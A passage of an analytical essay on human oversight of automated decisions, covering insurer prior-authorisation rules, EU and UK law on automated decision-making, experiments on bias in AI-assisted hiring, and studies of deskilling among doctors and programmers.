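| California SB 1120 | A doctor or other competent licensed professional | Treating doctor's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | No minimum |
| Texas SB 815 | Not an automated system, even in part | Left to other Texas rules | No minimum |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director, individually | Own independent judgement, not solely another's recommendation | No minimum |
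| Medicare Advantage rules | A doctor or other professional with relevant expertise | Medical history, doctors' recommendations, clinical notes | No minimum; seven days at most for standard requests from 2026 |
| WISeR pilot | A licensed clinician | Medicare's coverage criteria | No minimum |

The only time limit in the table is a maximum. It protects patients from delay, which can be as harmful as refusal, but it also adds to the pressure on reviewers with long queues.

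There is little evidence that any of these rules has changed how reviewers work. UnitedHealth says its coordinators have not used nH Predict for prior authorisation since May 2023, a month after CMS published its rule. The rule may have prompted the change, but so may the critical press coverage that had begun in March. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, contrasting insurers' claims that they were easing prior authorisation with new reports from the health department's inspector general. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, announced similar letters to CVS and Humana. The senators read the reports as proof that insurers still use prior authorisation to refuse care to older people. If they are right, the federal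 rule seems not to have solved the problem, though there is no comparison group to show how many refusals there would have been without it.

Cigna's use of PxDx is a reason to doubt rules that require only a doctor's signature. Many states already required a doctor's review while Cigna was using the system, and Cigna had a doctor sign every batch. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law, which requires an objective and flexible evaluation of each case. But the system had been running for over ten years by then, and the regulator was responding to a reporter's description of it.

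A duty to consider the patient's records is easier to enforce when the insurer's software logs which files a reviewer opened and for how long. A fixed minimum time would be easy to evade, since a reviewer could leave a file open without reading it. Regulators could still ask for the logs and investigate the fastest reviewers first. Insurers may already have the data, since the average review time of 1.2 seconds came from Cigna's own documents.

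## European and British rules on human oversight of automated decisions

Most of the American rules on insurers specify who must make a denial and what that person must consider. European and British lawmakers have also tried to define what makes a person's involvement real. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people rights against certain automated decisions about them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 governs how companies build and supervise high-risk AI systems. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions.

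### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, many of which help make decisions about jobs, education, migration or access to essential services. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples below use a hypothetical recruiter whose software grades job applicants.

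| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it learned from few applicants over 55, and notices when it starts to grade nearly all of them low |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She remembers that people tend to accept such grades too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a grade of 70 is a rank, not a 70 per cent chance of doing the job well |
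| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She interviews someone with a low grade |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She halts a batch of automatic rejections |

A recruiter could have all five abilities and still accept every grade. On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that she can remain aware of it, and awareness may change little. In the investment experiment, telling people that the chatbot's bank profited from their choice did not weaken the chatbot's influence, though the warning was about the adviser's interests rather than people's own habits.

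Article 14 sets no minimum time for each case, but it requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could therefore argue that nobody can effectively oversee 60,000 files a month.

The overseer also has to see an alternative before she can choose it over the system's selection. If the software shows the recruiter eight of 200 applicants, she can reject all eight, but she can't reinstate an applicant she was never shown. The text does not explicitly require a system to show the options it has dropped, though a regulator might read the duty to explain the system's limits as covering what it filters out.

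A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker misses 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both. If the same blurred photographs tend to fool both checkers, and the second misses 60 per cent of the false matches the first missed, 12 per cent get through. EU or national law may waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work, which include some of the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

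The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, also has duties. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* points to Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority. Authority is probably the hardest of the three to verify. For example, a recruiter may have an override button but have to defend each use of it in writing to her manager. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

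The EU AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems don't cover a manager choosing among three plans for cutting delivery costs, because software for choosing carriers is not in a high-risk field. The 2024 text of the Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. This could exempt many systems that list options for a person to choose from, but not those that profile people, as software that grades applicants does.

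Article 14 doesn't yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. It will therefore be years before there is evidence of how Article 14 works in practice.

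### Article 22 and the credit score

The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* explains that Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

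A lender might try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "refuse" after the computer does, then saying that a person decided. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and said that it merely supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

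The Court took the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include calculating the probability that a person will repay.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, meaning that software used personal data to evaluate someone.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

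The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law would have a gap. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could say that a person had decided, but the lender would usually be unable to explain the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked at who had real authority over the loan, even though the lender had formal authority.

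The judgment does not set a threshold for "strongly". It also left the German court to examine whether national law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

A company that builds its own system cannot share the responsibility with an outside agency. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, notes that Uber had built the system itself and still owed people meaningful human involvement, so the duty does not depend on the AI Act's distinction between developers and deployers.

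### From a score to a shortlist

The Court ruled only on a score, so a later court could decline to extend its reasoning to shortlists.

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, the software passes eight of them to the recruiter, and she interviews all eight and hires one. She clearly decided against the other seven. The software alone rejected the 192 whose applications she never saw, and each of them lost the chance of a job, so all three of the Court's conditions seem to be met. The same shortlist could then be a human decision about eight people and an automated decision about 192.

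The employer might reply that the recruiter can open the full list at any time. The extension then depends on whether she draws strongly on the shortlist. If the firm's records show that 396 of her last 400 interviewees came from shortlists, that resembles the "almost every case" in SCHUFA, but she might have read all the applications and agreed with the software. A log of the files she opened would distinguish such agreement from reliance on the shortlist, much as it would for an insurer's medical directors.

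Two other objections are stronger. First, a credit score is a conclusion about one person, whereas a place on a shortlist also depends on who else applied. With eight places and 200 applicants, 192 people will miss out whatever the method. Second, SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account, while a recruitment vendor often just processes data on the employer's instructions. In that case the duties under Article 22 would fall on the employer. Rejected applicants could still hold the employer responsible, but the employer might not be able to explain the ranking.

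Even on a generous reading, Article 22 would protect only the people whom the decisions concern. It would give a job applicant rights against the shortlist, but would not give the recruiter a right to see more candidates. A manager choosing between delivery plans would have no right to more options either, since the plans are not decisions about her.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain has replaced Article 22 with a test of what the person contributes to the decision. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which kinds of case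 count as having meaningful human involvement.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for significant decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. Companies may fully automate these only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law requires it and there is a substantial public interest.

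The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has had that opportunity, but under the general test a British court could find that the doctor's involvement was not meaningful. If the court also found the denials significant, an insurer using patients' diagnoses would have to meet the stricter conditions for health data.

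Human review has two roles in this system, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public services written with the law firm Shoosmiths. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also provide it to comply with the law. The first role can give organisations a reason to hire reviewers who simply approve the software's proposals, especially if little involvement is needed to count as "meaningful". Suppose a council's software proposes to refuse 1,000 grant applications, 50 of them wrongly. If the council automates the refusals, all 1,000 people get the four safeguards. If it adds a reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful, they lose those safeguards, although other laws may give them similar rights. A reviewer who catches only ten of the mistakes would leave 40 people with a wrong refusal and fewer means of challenging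 it.

The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published in March, explains the new rules and says it will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO proposes to define "decision" broadly. In an article on what the ICO expects of employers, the legal directory Chambers says that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. Someone who reviews a rejection after the applicant has received it may be providing a safeguard but did not take part in the decision.

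This could cover the 192 unseen applicants even without relying on SCHUFA, which British courts may consider but need not follow. If rejecting an applicant is a decision, and no one could influence the rejection before it took effect, human involvement in choosing among the other eight seems irrelevant.

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Employers appear to need that guidance. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) also cited evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

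The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The government had two months to reply to the committee's recommendations.

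*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), a personal essay by a government scientific adviser, explains that under the committee's standard, the reviewer should know enough and be independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs enough time, and permission to act on that view.

The committee's standard is demanding. In the Greenfields trial, the AI agent's position usually came first, and even analysts who had already taken the opposite one mostly deferred to it. To meet the standard, reviewers would often have to study a case and record a view before seeing the machine's answer, which would use up much of the time the machine was supposed to save. An organisation could require this only for a random sample of cases and the most important decisions.

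The committee also objects that British law places most of the responsibility on those who use AI systems and little on those who design them. It wants duties throughout the supply chain and prior approval for high-risk systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that these duties would depend on each company's role and how serious the risk is. The duties would extend the law to meta decision rights, since the developer who sets a cut-off may influence an applicant's chances more than the recruiter who uses the system.

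### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's own research service, tested whether people who can override an AI system stop it from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in three stages:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people played the part of applicants for jobs and loans. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of experimental money, which tripled, and chose how much to give back.
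2. The researchers trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left gender and nationality out.
3. A total of 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs. Chance determined whether they worked alone (460 people), with the fair version (474) or with the generic one (477).

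The professionals earned more if the people they picked did more sums or returned more money. Professionals with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for every characteristic, and could ignore both. The generic version of the AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Working alone, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, their preference for women disappeared, but their bias by nationality remained. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. Despite the warning, they were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one.

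The professionals did not follow either closely. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, they picked that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it.

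The professionals often ignored the software, but its gender bias still affected their decisions, because even a small influence can matter if it always goes in the same direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that women win 520 of 1,000 contests against men when the professionals work alone. If the software changes the outcome of a net 50 contests in the man's favour, women win 470, and their slight advantage becomes a slight disadvantage. To prevent this, the professionals would have had to ignore the software specifically in the cases where gender had changed the grade, rather than at random.

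The experiment gave participants much of what Article 14 requires. They knew about the system's main flaw, saw how each characteristic had contributed to a grade and could override every recommendation. But they had no training or stop button, and nobody had made them responsible for preventing discrimination. They could also earn money by accepting the generic version's discriminatory recommendations, because it was more accurate in the researchers' tests, at about 92 per cent against 85 for the fair version. Employers may face the same temptation, but the stakes here were a few euros and the job was five minutes of arithmetic. Trained overseers with a clear duty might do better. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that information and an override are enough.

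Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted more guidance on when to override the software and more feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Article 14 lets the overseer override the software but doesn't specify when she should.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy-innovation team, concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes similar evidence from an American experiment in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI advice. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in the advice, even when that bias was moderate.

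### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Results like these support the American scholar Ben Green's argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). According to Crick's summary, Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they often assume people can perform oversight that the evidence suggests they can't perform reliably. Green also claims that such policies themselves do harm by legitimising flawed systems.

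Suppose a benefits agency wants software that flags claims as fraudulent, and ten of every 100 flags are wrong. Critics object, but their objection becomes much weaker when the agency promises that a caseworker will check every flag. If the caseworker catches two of the ten mistakes, eight innocent people still come under suspicion, and the agency has bought a system it might otherwise have had to reject. When one of the eight complains, the vendor can say its software only gave advice, and the agency can blame the caseworker.

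Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before a government body adopts an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate for that decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it through a democratic process. This would shift the burden of proof to the institution. At present, critics usually have to show that an overseer is failing, often without access to the records.

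That evidence is hard to produce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper on Article 14, argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. For example, an inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not whether anyone would press it in time.

An agency can still measure some failures. It could plant 200 wrong flags among real ones, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and count how many its caseworkers reject. If they reject 150, the true rejection rate is probably between 69 and 81 per cent. This works only if each planted case has a right answer. To measure whether the software sways staff between two acceptable applicants, the agency would need a comparison like the Joint Research Centre's, in which some staff work with the software and others without it.

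To test whether the software rejects applicants the recruiter would want to interview, an employer could return 100 randomly chosen rejects to her pile without marking them. If she wanted to interview 12 of them, she would probably have wanted to meet about 23 of every 192 people the software rejected.

A small council might find this testing too expensive, and the results could go out of date when the software is updated. An agency might also test the algorithm but assume that the staff it would replace make sound decisions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals working without AI had biases of their own, so an agency that had to prove only that its software was fair could end up keeping a worse process. Including a group of unaided staff in every test would address this problem and show whether the software was worth adopting.

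### Reasons to keep a human duty

Requiring human reviewers might be worthwhile even if they are poor at catching errors, because people who face automated decisions need more than accuracy.

A person affected by an automated decision first needs someone who can change the outcome. Crick observes that she may not know AI influenced the decision, and that a general account of how the system works may explain little about her own case. Statistical tests measure how often a system fails, but they don't correct the error in her case. A reviewer who handles complaints sees fewer cases than one who approves a stream of proposals, has a reason to doubt the result, and hears facts the software never had. Nick van Terheyden's appeal against Cigna succeeded once an outside reviewer had read his records. Since few people appeal, such reviews can supplement a test of the whole system but not replace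 it.

Accountability is a weaker argument for having a person sign off on decisions, at least in the way most organisations arrange it. A named decision-maker can explain a refusal, and her employer can sanction her if she was careless. But it is unfair to blame her for a system that she neither chose nor had time to check. Green's criticism applies fully here, and the duty should go to someone with control over the system. A director who had to certify each year that the agency's oversight worked would have a reason to run the tests and the budget to fix any problems they revealed.

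The argument from dignity is that someone who is about to lose a home or an income is entitled to a hearing from a person who can understand what the loss means, even if software would reach the same answer. The argument therefore does not depend on error rates. Some people, however, would rather have a quick and consistent answer from a machine than face an official who may dislike them, and the experiment with recruiters and bankers gives them some reason for that preference. A right to ask for a human decision would satisfy both groups better than a compulsory human signature.

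When a reviewer signs a decision without reading the file, the applicant gets no hearing and is misled about who considered her case. The agency would show her more respect by telling her that software made the decision. In Britain, that would also give her the legal right to have a person review it.

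## The Polish colonoscopy study: skill after months of AI assistance

A human reviewer is useful only if she can still do the work without the software. A law or an employer can give her the right to decide, but her ability comes from practice, and she gets less practice when software does part of the work. Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after relying on automation. It develops over weeks or years, so an hour-long experiment like the Greenfields trial can show deference but not deskilling.

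The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues). After the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it.

### Before and after the software arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The AI analyses the camera's video in real time and marks suspicious spots on her screen (Michigan Public, 2025).

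The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients has a rate of 28 per cent, however many she finds in each patient. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. But the rate can fall because a doctor misses more adenomas or because fewer of her patients have them.

The four centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the roughly three months before the AI arrived in late 2021 with those from the AI-off days in the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged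 28 years' experience.

| Period | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. In 1,000 examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but the doctors found only about 90 of these in total, too few to rule out a moderate change.

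### Other reasons for the fall

The doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones, and the median age fell from 62 to 59 between the two periods. For age alone to lower the detection rate by 6 points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 points (6 ÷ 0.208), which is unlikely given such a small change in the median. The second group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. The decline in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

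Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested to the Science Media Centre that the doctors may have been tired or rushed, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But those figures cover only diagnostic examinations. The doctors' total workload may have changed much less, because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. These new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways nobody recorded.

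One centre accounts for much of the fall. Its rate dropped from 39.7 per cent to about 27.6, while the combined rate at the other three fell from 24.7 to 20.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the larger falls at centres with high starting rates may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by one closer to the average.

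The results with AI are another reason for doubt. An earlier randomised trial found that this software raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors' skills and patients had stayed the same, they should have found adenomas in about 34 per cent of examinations with AI (28.4 × 1.2), but they found them in 25.3 per cent. A change in patients could explain both this low rate and the fall in detection without AI. If doctors with undiminished skills could find adenomas in only 21 per cent of the new patients, the software would raise that to about 25 per cent.

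Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. Doctors who work without AI in a trial often use it on other days, which may make them worse at working unaided. At the Polish centres, AI seemed to add 2.9 points compared with the AI-off days, but both rates were below the original 28.4 per cent. An employer could make the same mistake by comparing new software with the unaided work of staff who already rely on it, so it should measure their unaided work before introducing the software.

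### Lost skill or changed habits

If the fall was real, lack of practice probably did not cause it. Each doctor did an average of about 42 unaided examinations in the first period and 34 in the second, and someone with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget how to find a polyp in three months. A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software to mark polyps may look less actively even when it is off.

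Such a habit might fade once doctors stop using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 with it and 27.2 afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with AI, then fell to 36.3 without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, only the less experienced doctors' rise with AI was statistically significant.

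Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But their result does not rule out a lasting effect, because among the experienced doctors it is compatible with a fall to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI also did not help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

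*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues describe some contrary evidence from a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, skill reallocation. When software reliably takes over a task, doctors practise it less and focus more on others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This shift could be worthwhile, but the detection rate at the Polish centres showed no sign of a benefit on days when the AI was on, and the study did not measure most of the other tasks. In a reply printed with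 the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

The colonoscopy software marks things the doctor can already see on her screen. It doesn't propose treatments or remove options, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI-written menus. A menu could weaken skill more, because the doctor still searches the bowel herself when the AI is on, whereas a manager who receives three finished plans may stop thinking of plans altogether. It could also weaken skill less if the plans teach the manager about possibilities she had never considered.

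### Developers learning a new library

A trial with programmers came closer to this situation because its AI could do the whole task, though it tested whether people acquired a new skill rather than whether they lost an old one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to work with or without an AI assistant while learning Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several waiting tasks at once. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the 52 developers were mostly junior and had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but did not know Trio. They coded two features and then took a quiz.

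The group with AI scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those who coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and correcting errors). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and identified six ways of using the AI, three of which preserved learning.

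| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | Below 40% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had the AI check the code and solve its problems | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 65% or more |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 65% or more |
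| Asked only about concepts and solved the task themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

The people who asked only about concepts made many errors and fixed them without help. They were still the second fastest group, behind those who handed over the whole task. If the pattern holds for menus, a manager would learn more by asking the agent how carriers set their prices and then drafting a plan than by choosing from finished plans.

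The table cannot prove this, because participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of AI-assisted programming, warns that groups this small are not sufficient evidence on their own. Participants also took the quiz straight after the task, so it doesn't measure what they remembered a month later. Anthropic expects agents that do more of the work to have a larger effect than the trial's assistant.

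*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)* found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who used AI in place of their own reasoning tended to develop less skill.

An employer may not notice a difference in skill while the AI is available. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one has used it to learn and the other to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of an online programming site where nothing prevents the use of AI, and checked which of them reached two major competitions that ban it. The results are consistent with the idea that the qualifying rounds admit people who add AI to their practice and exclude those who replace practice with it. But the study observed people's choices and did not assign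 them a way of using AI.

### Responsible for the rare failures

The developers' weakness at debugging would matter most when the AI's code failed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. The more a system can do, the less its operator practises and the less she knows about what it is doing. She remains responsible for the rare and often difficult cases it can't handle, and she is least prepared for them.

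Suppose an operator used to handle 1,000 cases a year and software now handles 990 of them. She has a hundredth of her former practice, and the ten cases left to her are probably the hardest. If the software improves and handles 999, she gets one case a year.

Automation may still be worthwhile. If the operator gets eight of the ten hard cases right, she gets two wrong. If the better software leaves her only one case, she can get at most one wrong, even if she has lost all her skill. Bainbridge's argument is a reason not to rely on the operator as the main safeguard, but it doesn't show that the work was safer before automation.

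The example also assumes that the software detects the cases it can't handle. A menu that leaves out the best plan looks like any other, so the manager may not realise that she needs to step in. She could notice the omission only by thinking of the missing plan herself, which she may have stopped practising.

### When each deference is rational

Bainbridge's argument is about failures, but people's judgement might also erode when they use software that rarely fails. The law professor Thomas A. Smith considers this possibility in *The Death of Judgment?*, an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). He assumes that a machine's advice is reliably better than the person's own decision, so deferring to it is often rational. But over a career, many sound decisions to defer may weaken the abilities that meaningful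 human control requires.

Suppose a benefits officer decides 90 per cent of cases correctly and her software decides 95 per cent correctly (both figures are invented, as is the one below). If she always follows the software, she makes five fewer mistakes in every 100 cases. She loses almost no skill by following it once, but after five years without working through a case, she might decide only 75 per cent correctly on her own. She would then have an even stronger reason to defer to the software and be less able to notice if it got worse.

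Institutions add to the pressure if they require reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. If an officer with a long queue must spend half an hour writing a memo to reject the software's answer but can accept it with a click, she may accept answers she doubts. Smith argues that encouraging people to be braver will not help, because they became dependent through reasonable choices rather than a lack of courage.

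One could object that an officer who values her future skill should not always defer to the software. She could work through every twentieth case before looking at its answer, which would take little time. But the whole burden falls on her, while much of the benefit goes to her employer and to future claimants. So it is reasonable to treat this as a problem of institutional design, as Smith does, and to have the employer set aside the time.

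Smith gives different reasons for preserving judgement in private and official decisions. Someone deciding about her own life may value taking part in the decision and can weigh that against a better result. When an official decides for others, the people affected have a claim to a decision by someone accountable for it. A judge may therefore use a machine's analysis, but she has to adopt it as her own rather than merely sign it. Systems that prepare the record can also determine which questions reach her, and a review of outcomes would not detect this.

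Smith's argument doesn't establish whether judgement erodes or how fast, and neither does Schrage's warning that convenient agents can weaken strategic judgement. The Polish study and the developers' trial make some erosion plausible, but neither followed people over a career.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without much harm. Few office workers can do long division quickly, but this hardly affects their work because calculators are cheap and almost always right. To the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, which requires keeping track of a plan while it runs. This is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but not to expect people to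 fail at it.

People can safely lose a skill if the tool is dependable without it and nobody needs the skill to check the tool. Finding adenomas doesn't yet meet both conditions. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to examine the whole bowel wall. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, found that AI did not significantly raise the detection rate at centres where the rate was already high. Most of the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were very small, and they found about as many advanced ones without it.

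Some programming skills are more like long division, which people rarely need to do by hand anymore. Anthropic expects remembering the exact form of commands to matter less than understanding a program's design. It considers debugging important for oversight, but people may not need to do all the checking themselves. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, an automated reviewer caught far more of the dangerous ones than people did. If software becomes better than people at both writing and checking code, keeping every developer's debugging skills sharp might not be worth the effort.

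The manager who chooses between closing a depot and risking a strike needs a different kind of skill. She still has to judge how much the drivers' jobs should count, even if software can forecast the savings better than she can. If she stops practising that judgement, more accurate forecasts cannot replace it.

### Keeping reviewers alert and in practice

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from people who were using AI to do a task rather than supervising an agent, and some comes from a blog post and an anonymous Reddit user. Their claim is therefore stronger than their evidence supports, but the remedies they collect are worth considering even if the damage is smaller than they fear. Their paper reports no new experiment, although other studies have tested some of the ideas.

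| Remedy | What it would involve | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to a view first | The reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's | Partial. Greenfields analysts who had already taken a side followed the agent less often, but chance did not determine who took one |
| Reasoning probes | The system asks what evidence would change the reviewer's mind | Mixed. BIT's reflective chatbot had no clear effect on sunk-cost bias |
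| Planted errors | The employer inserts known mistakes and counts how many the reviewer catches | Anthropic used one to measure attention, but did not test whether planting errors improves it |
| Rotation | People alternate between aided and unaided work | Discouraging. Detection fell at the Polish centres although their doctors did this |
| Skill maintenance | People regularly do the whole task without AI | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with AI agents |
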